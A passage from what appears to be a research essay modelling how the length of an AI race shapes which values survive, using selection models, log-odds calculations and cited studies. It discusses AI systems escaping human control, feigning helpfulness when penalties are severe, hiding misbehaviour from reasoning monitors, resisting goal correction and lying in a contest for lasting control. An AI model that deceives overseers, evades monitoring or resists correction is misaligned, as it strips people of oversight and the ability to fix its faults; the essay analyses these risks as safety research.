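| All four of these changes | 99.7% |
| Baseline plus a reward of 0.05 in normal times | 10.7% |
| Baseline plus a reward of 0.20 in normal times | 36.4% |

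These percentages depend on ranges that Lo and Zhao chose for illustration, so they are not probabilities that people will survive. Comparing the rows is more useful. No single change to the ranges raises the share much above a fifth, but a reward worth 20 per cent of normal growth raises it to more than a third.

The baseline assumes that AI can't restore itself at all, which makes selection more likely to favor helpful behaviour. If AI had even a tenth of the human capacity for restoration, selection would favor no helpful behaviour in 95 per cent of the baseline draws.

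The conditions that favor helping people could also disappear during a long period. An AI lineage might invest in its own backup systems, and once these protect it better than helping people does for the same resources, selection favors independence. If the AI population grows while people can restore only a fixed number of systems, each system also has less to gain from human help.

People may also lose the incentive to choose carefully. Someone who investigates which systems deserve help does all the work, but everyone may benefit. Lo and Zhao represent this as natural selection among humans, which is too slow to matter in most races because a generation takes 25 to 30 years. But companies could have the same problem within months if each left the investigating to the others.

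Over a long period with many competitors, luck can decide the outcome. In 52 per cent of one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, selection favored enough helpfulness for lasting human growth within ten human generations. An early run of failures could save people by slowing the AI population's growth until there were enough people to make their help valuable.

The model leaves out much of the competition for control. Its systems don't plan ahead, and companies don't decide which of them to copy. A lineage whose members all act together can't insure itself by mixing helpful and unhelpful members, and selection favors either complete helpfulness or none. An AI system that has won control and no longer needs anyone to restore it also has no use for this insurance. If it has no rivals by then, selection among lineages won't remove its helpfulness, but dependence on others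 won't protect that helpfulness either.

### Penalties that reward pretence

While people still control which systems run, they can penalise harmful ones directly. Lo and Zhao show that a stronger penalty isn't always better. In one example, a system's growth falls by 10 per cent if it is genuinely helpful, 15 per cent if it pretends to be helpful, and 20 per cent if it escapes human control. Inspectors misjudge one system in ten, and the penalty reduces the growth of any system they judge self-directed.

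Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Self-directed systems still grow fastest at 10 per cent, but pretending wins at 90 per cent, because an honest system risks a severe punishment whenever an inspector makes a mistake.

Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues that found something similar in training. Under strong training, penalising misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. A government with plenty of time could start with a moderate penalty, measure the results and adjust it. In a short race, the government might get only one choice, and fear of disaster could lead it to set a penalty so severe that it rewards pretence.

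### Even many rounds may be too few

Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens after people stop controlling which systems spread. For 40 generations, a penalty on self-directed behaviour and a reward for helping made most of the AI population helpful. Then both ended, and the only incentive left was humans restoring systems after failures. In the three cases they tested, selection then pushed the helpful share toward 20, 38 and 48 per cent in the long run.

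The population moved towards these levels slowly. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the average helpful share during the first human generation was still at least 87 per cent. The median time to come within five percentage points of the long-run level was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, depending on the case. Lo and Zhao assume that an AI generation lasts between three months and a year, so the change would take at least 150 years. The 115 rounds that might fit into a six-and-a-half-year race are less than a fifth of the 600 generations needed in the fastest case.

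Selection is slow here because types with nearly the best mixture grow almost as fast as the best one. Helpfulness disappears faster when nothing rewards it. If helping reduces growth by 5 per cent and people restore systems indiscriminately, the ratio of always-helpful systems to self-directed ones falls by a factor of about 13 in 50 generations. A race of 100 rounds might therefore remove a value that slows growth and brings no reward, but hardly affect one whose benefits nearly make up for the slower growth.

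If developers begin with well-behaved AI, weak selection may act too slowly to spoil its behaviour before the race ends. But if selection favours behaviour that is better than the starting behaviour and very rare, even a long race may end before it spreads. Tests soon after controls end could also be misleading, because they would mostly show behaviour the controls had produced.

AI agents could go through 600 rounds of selection in less than two years if each round took a day. But a day would count as a round only if people restored or rewarded the helpful agents that day. If shared failures happen once every few years, they can select among agents only that often, even if the agents copy themselves more frequently.

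### What a short race preserves

If the timing argument is right, a short race leaves the winner with roughly the values it had at the start, preserving faults just as well as kindness or honesty. A model might have picked up an odd goal because its training data happened to reward it, or might flatter people because users gave flattering answers higher ratings. If one company won within weeks, its leaders might impose aims that most of the world had never accepted.

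Small groups are a particular concern because victory can make their choices permanent. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world government would be unusually stable because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and its economy could stagnate without falling behind a rival's.

A longer race gives people more chances to find such faults before they become permanent. Suppose a model has a hidden fault, and testing in each round has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that nobody has found the fault is 59 per cent after 5 rounds and 2 per cent after 37. These figures are too optimistic if every test misses the same kind of fault. They also don't account for whether the developer will correct a fault that makes money.

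Fixing a flaw also takes calendar time. In a takeoff that lasted a week, a developer that stopped for even a few days to fix one could lose the lead.

A winner could instead correct its mistakes after the race, when it no longer has rivals to fear. It could consult other people, take more time to test its AI and change its plans. Assadi discusses reasons why people's values might converge if they had more time to think. Some political disagreements may be about facts, and better evidence could settle them. If morality has objective truths, people might discover them, and even if it doesn't, careful reflection might lead most people to similar views. Under those conditions, it would matter less who won.

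But the winner would have to be willing to reconsider. A board that believes it may be wrong can keep learning after it wins, while an AI system that protects its current goals from any change will keep its faults. A short race would preserve the willingness to accept correction, along with the winner's other values, if the winner had it to begin with.

### A long period without a winner

A long race might never end in one power's control. Assadi thinks strong agreements among states, or defence becoming much easier than attack, could still prevent competition from deciding the future. With a strong enough defensive advantage, a society can keep practices that slow its growth without being conquered by stronger neighbours. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands, for example, kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

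Distance might do the same in space. Groups could compete hard until they were safe, then return to their other aims. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimates that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The same commenter would want serious precautions if space warfare didn't favor the defender strongly enough.

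Assadi offers a way to estimate the risk that competition will decide the future. If world government, strong coordination and strong defence are the only ways to prevent this, then

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ chance of no world government × chance of no strong coordination × chance of no strong defensive advantage,

where each chance assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. He gives no figures of his own. Someone who put the three chances at 50, 70 and 60 per cent would get at least 21 per cent, before allowing for the possibility that people die out first. The result is only a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

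If no power wins and no safeguard appears, selection continues indefinitely. Even a 1 per cent advantage per round, which may be too small to matter in a race for control, would then be enough to displace a value, provided the advantage lasted and successors inherited the trait behind it.

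## Short, medium and long races compared in one calculation

The winner's values depend on who entered the race, how the field changed during it and how the final contest chose among the remaining contenders. Each of these multiplies the odds that the winner holds a given value, so one can add their logarithms:

final log-odds = log-odds at entry + (number of rounds × shift per round) + shift from the final contest.

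A shift is negative if the value disadvantages its holders. If the final log-odds are L, the chance that the winner holds the value is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). The sum is exact if the value disadvantages its holders by the same amount in every round, and if each contender's chance of winning the final contest is proportional to its size, reduced by a fixed factor if it holds the value.

The inputs below are illustrative and come from no published source. The results are arithmetic, not forecasts.

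### Three races

Suppose companies that start with half of the market refuse to deceive customers. Each seven-week round shifts the log-odds by −0.05, so the honest companies fall about 5 per cent behind the others each round and about 31 per cent behind over a year. The final contest shifts the log-odds by −0.5, so an honest company has a 38 per cent chance of beating an otherwise equal rival.

| Length of race | Rounds | Shift from the rounds | Shift from the final contest | Final log-odds | Chance that the winner is honest |
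|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | −0.35 | −0.5 | −0.85 | 30% |
| 5 years | 37 | −1.85 | −0.5 | −2.35 | 9% |
| 20 years | 149 | −7.45 | −0.5 | −7.95 | 0.04% |

In the one-year race, the final contest damages honesty more than all seven rounds of selection combined. The two effects are equal in a race of about 16 months.

Shortening the race from 20 years to five multiplies the odds of an honest winner by about 270 but adds only nine percentage points to the probability. Shortening it from five years to one multiplies the odds by only 4.5 but adds 21 points. Shortening the race therefore raises the probability of an honest winner most when the race is already fairly short.

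A sharper final contest can cancel that gain. If the contest shifts the log-odds by −2 instead of −0.5, the chance in the one-year race falls from 30 to 9 per cent, the same as in the five-year race with the milder contest. The extra −1.5 has the same effect as 30 more rounds, or four more years. If whatever made the race short, such as a sudden leap that put everything at stake at once, also made the final contest that much sharper, honesty would do no better than in the five-year race.

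### What a faster takeoff changes

Takeoff is only part of the race, so its speed matters less than these three cases suggest. If the race begins in 2023 and ends with an 18-month takeoff that starts in 2028, there is time for 48 seven-week rounds, and the same inputs give a 5 per cent chance of an honest winner. Cutting takeoff to a week removes 11 rounds and raises that chance to 9 per cent.

The difference can be larger if rounds speed up during takeoff. With weekly rounds, an 18-month takeoff adds 78 rounds to the 37 before it, and the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. If researchers compress the same takeoff into one week and still complete all 78, the chance stays at 0.2 per cent. If each round needs at least three days, only two fit into that week and the chance is 8 per cent. A fast takeoff makes a large difference here only if most of the rounds would happen during a slow takeoff and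 the fast one leaves no time for them.

### Changing one input at a time

| Case | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 30% | 9% | 0.04% |
| Sharper final contest (−2) | 9% | 2% | 0.008% |
| Value has no effect on success | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rounds shorten or lengthen with the race | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| The same, but three days of each round are fixed | 12% | 9% | 8% |
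| Rounds among companies, five years each | 38% | 37% | 33% |
| The same, with ten times the shift per round | 38% | 27% | 8% |
| Only a quarter of the field holds the value at entry | 12% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Value helps in the rounds and in the final contest | 70% | 91% | 99.96% |
| Value helps in the rounds but hurts in the final contest | 46% | 79% | 99.9% |

The length of the race doesn't matter for a value that has no effect on success, as may be true of a company's plans for the world after it wins.

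In the fourth row, the three races cover the same technical progress at different speeds, so each has 37 rounds. A round takes about ten days in the one-year race and 28 weeks in the 20-year race. A fixed delay of three days per round changes the results only slightly.

That row assumes that honest companies fall 5 per cent behind in every round, however short. If customers instead respond at their usual pace, the honest companies fall 31 per cent behind per year, whether the year contains seven rounds or 37. Calendar time then determines the result again, as the timing argument requires. The result therefore depends on whether a value's disadvantage grows with each new product or with each month customers have to choose between products.

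If a round of selection among companies takes five years, the one-year race ends before the first round is complete, so only the final contest matters. If each round shifts values no more than a model release does, even 20 years makes little difference. But a round in which companies go bankrupt and new ones replace them may select much more strongly. If each round shifts values ten times as much, the chance falls to 8 per cent in the 20-year race.

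The entry row starts with one honest company in four, which lowers the log-odds by 1.1, as much as 22 rounds of selection would. A strict enough entry filter can make a short race worse for honest companies than a longer one in which they start with a larger share. If they have only 18 per cent of the market at the start, their chance in the one-year race is 9 per cent, the same as in the five-year race when they start with half the market.

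### When a longer race favors the value

The timing argument reverses in the last two rows. If honesty wins customers, a longer race gives honest companies more time to grow. That growth can outweigh a disadvantage in the final contest, so someone who valued honesty would prefer the longer race.

A value may also give an advantage only occasionally. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same kind of model as Lo and Zhao, but its two actions are completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In its example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in the other 20 per cent. A lineage that always chooses the task does best until the environment first rewards the rule, and then dies out.

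That test is more likely to come in a longer race. At these rates, there is a 21 per cent chance that the rule goes unrewarded for seven rounds, but only a 0.03 per cent chance that it goes unrewarded for 37. If the environment rewards the rule only once in 20 rounds on average, the chances rise to 70 per cent for seven rounds and 15 per cent for 37. A short race can therefore end before a ruthless strategy meets the scandal or accident that would have ruined it. The model exaggerates how often such an event would eliminate a competitor, because real competitors can usually survive one bad round.

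Fixed priorities may also fail when the stakes rise. Brennan and colleagues show that if an agent gives fixed weights to the task and the rule, a sufficiently valuable task will always outweigh the rule. A company might be honest in every ordinary round and still lie in a contest for lasting control. By lying, it would avoid the disadvantage of honesty in that contest, but it would be misleading to count it as an honest winner.

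### Rounds that depend partly on luck

The 0.04 per cent for the 20-year race is much too precise if only a few companies hold the value, because their success also depends on many other things. Suppose each round still shifts the log-odds by −0.05 on average, but the actual shift is equally likely to be +0.35 or −0.45. The average chance of an honest winner is then 33 per cent after one year, 22 per cent after five and 6 per cent after 20. In about 5 per cent of 20-year races, a long run of luck makes the honest companies favourites even after the penalty in the final contest.

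Swings of this size are plausible, since the log-odds between Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates moved by about 0.3 per seven-week round in the first seven months of 2026. Luck matters less in a population of thousands of AI agents, where it largely cancels out.

Lo and Zhao's model shows the same effect. In each generation, the better-adapted type has a 60 per cent chance of gaining ground and a 40 per cent chance of losing the same amount. By the binomial formula, it has a 29 per cent chance of being rarer after seven generations than at the start, about 11 per cent after 37 and less than 1 per cent after 149. So we may learn little about which values competition favors from who wins a short race.

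Uncertainty about the shift per round also raises the chance in a long race. If there is a 50 per cent chance that honesty is no disadvantage until the final contest, the chance for the 20-year race is about 19 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from this possibility.

### A published model with the opposite result

No published model seems to combine repeated rounds and a final contest in this way. The closest may be the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which varies the number of development steps before one developer wins a large prize.

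Each step pays 4, most of which goes to the faster developer, and the prize at the end is 10,000. Safe developers pay 1 per step for precautions. Unsafe ones avoid that cost and work 1.5 times as fast, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. They may also be caught during a step and earn nothing for it. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more.

In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the ordinary benefit, and unsafe development spreads unless the risk of a setback is above about 78 per cent. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across one race against each type of rival, an unsafe developer therefore wins three times as much as a safe one in two-thirds of the time, or 4.5 times as much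 per step. Safe development does better only if setbacks leave unsafe developers with less than 1/4.5, or about 22 per cent, of their winnings.

In a race of a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 per step, so developers' payoffs come mainly from the ordinary benefits. Safe development then dominates if setbacks or detection are likely enough. With a 60 per cent risk of a setback, dominance shifts from unsafe development in short races to safe development in long ones.

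This contradicts the timing argument's usual conclusion but doesn't refute the argument, because the steps here are stages of work within one race, not rounds of selection, and imitation continues until the population reaches a long-run balance. The length of the race changes which behaviour does better, whereas in the timing argument it changes how many times the same advantage can act. A fuller model would need both effects, because the shift per round may depend on how near the prize is.

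*To regulate or not* also assumes that developers meet at random. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) studies the same game when developers interact within a structured population instead.

Most other models contain only a final contest. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which every firm chooses its safety level once. Roussel and colleagues leave a contest with a sequence of moves for future work.

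### What caution costs in the final contest

Nobody appears to have used data from real competition to estimate how much a given precaution lowers a contender's chance of winning. Gan's model comes closest, because it converts delay into log-odds of winning. Each month behind a rival lowers them by 0.075, so a shift of −0.5 corresponds to a delay of nearly seven months and −2 to about 27 months.

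Gan chose this rate so that his racing laboratories would use half of their computing power for capability research. That condition determines only the product of the rate and the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, and Gan assumes that share is one-half. If it were a quarter, the rate would have to be twice as high to produce the same behaviour, and a year's head start would multiply a laboratory's odds by six instead of 2.5.

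The assumed risk of catastrophe matters even more. In Gan's main case, racing laboratories face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, so only a large reward for speed could explain why they race. If the chance is 25 per cent instead, his equations imply a rate of about 0.01 per month. A year's head start then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, and a shift of −0.5 would require a delay of more than four years. The same racing behaviour is therefore compatible with a final contest in which caution is a severe disadvantage or hardly any disadvantage at all.

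A lead can offset the disadvantage of some caution. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. At Gan's main rate, a lead of that length would add 0.53 to the log-odds, just enough to cancel the −0.5. The smallest gap Epoch AI found, four months, would add 0.3, and the largest, 14 months, would add about 1.05. These are only rough equivalents, since Gan's rate concerns a commercial prize.

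In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a side that pauses alone takes a penalty of 0.75 or 1.5. In the one-year race, these penalties would give the cautious side a 25 or 14 per cent chance of winning, respectively. The penalty is zero if both sides pause or both race, so an agreement that everyone keeps removes it.

People may also stop being cautious once a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played a race in which an unsafe round brought 1.5 steps of progress and a safe round brought one. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind were more likely to choose it than those who were ahead. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers chose to compare race positions and opponents' moves only after the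 experiment had begun, so those patterns need a separate test.

The experiment can't show how much safety reduces the chance of winning a real race, because its rules set the disadvantage in advance. Whoever plays more unsafe rounds always finishes ahead, though the winner may then lose its earnings to a setback. A version with some luck in each step could measure how each safe choice changes the odds of winning under different rules. Researchers could also vary the speed gain between 1.5 and, say, 1.1 to find out when people stop thinking that caution puts them too far behind.

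### From generations to years

The formula treats each contender's values as fixed, but contenders can learn, copy one another or plan ahead. If half of the honest companies abandoned honesty at the start of the race, the results would match the row in which a quarter of the field holds the value at entry.

Lo and Zhao's simulations give a rough idea of how quickly learning could change a field. The table takes the number of generations needed to remove 99 per cent of the growth lost to poorly adapted behaviour and converts it to calendar time.

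| How the population adapts | Generations | If each takes a day | If each takes seven weeks | If each takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 5 months | 19.5 years | 145 years |
| With inherited learning | 22 | 3 weeks | 3 years | 22 years |
| With learning and one self-generated variant | 6.2 | 6 days | 10 months | 6 years |

At seven weeks per generation, selection alone would barely finish closing the behavioural gap within the 20-year race. Inherited learning would finish within the five-year race and close about half of the gap in the one-year race. Learning combined with one variant per generation would finish within the one-year race. If competition determines what contenders learn, a short race may protect values much less than the main calculation suggests.

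The seven-week figure comes from changes of leader on Epoch AI's index. In Lo and Zhao's model, each generation replaces the whole population, which a change of leader does not do. The conversion therefore shows only how long adaptation would take if a complete generation lasted seven weeks.

Long experience could slow the loss of a value. Brennan and colleagues find that if an agent remembers everything it has learned, doubling its training in a rule roughly doubles the opposing experience needed to reverse that training. Violations can become common before the reversal is complete, and an agent that forgets its earlier experience has less protection. A developer would therefore need to know how a model weighs old training against new before relying on the old training to last through a race.

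### How to measure the inputs

The number of rounds has the best evidence of any quantity in the formula, though that evidence is indirect. Epoch AI has measured how often the leading model changes, but not which traits developers carried forward. Developers could count rounds from their own records by listing which versions they trained, which they kept and why.

They could also measure the shift per round for some values. A company could randomly assign customers to an honest or a misleading version of the same sales agent and compare sales. If one version sells to 10 per cent of customers and the other to 9.5 per cent, the difference in log growth is about 0.05. Detecting it reliably would take about 56,000 conversations with each version, which a large company could easily collect. The company would then have to repeat its honesty tests on later models to learn whether they inherit the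 difference. It would also need to follow customers for months, since misleading them may raise sales at first but lose business later.

Surveying founders and similarly able people who stayed out would give an estimate of the log-odds at entry. The margin of error would be wide because there are few leading companies, and founders would have reasons to present themselves as responsible.

The final contest is the hardest part to measure. Past product releases could show how many customers a company loses for each month of delay, but customers can return, and a contest for lasting control may depend on armies, spies or governments that had no part in those sales. Laboratory races and military exercises could test particular assumptions, but nobody could observe the real contest enough times to estimate its odds.
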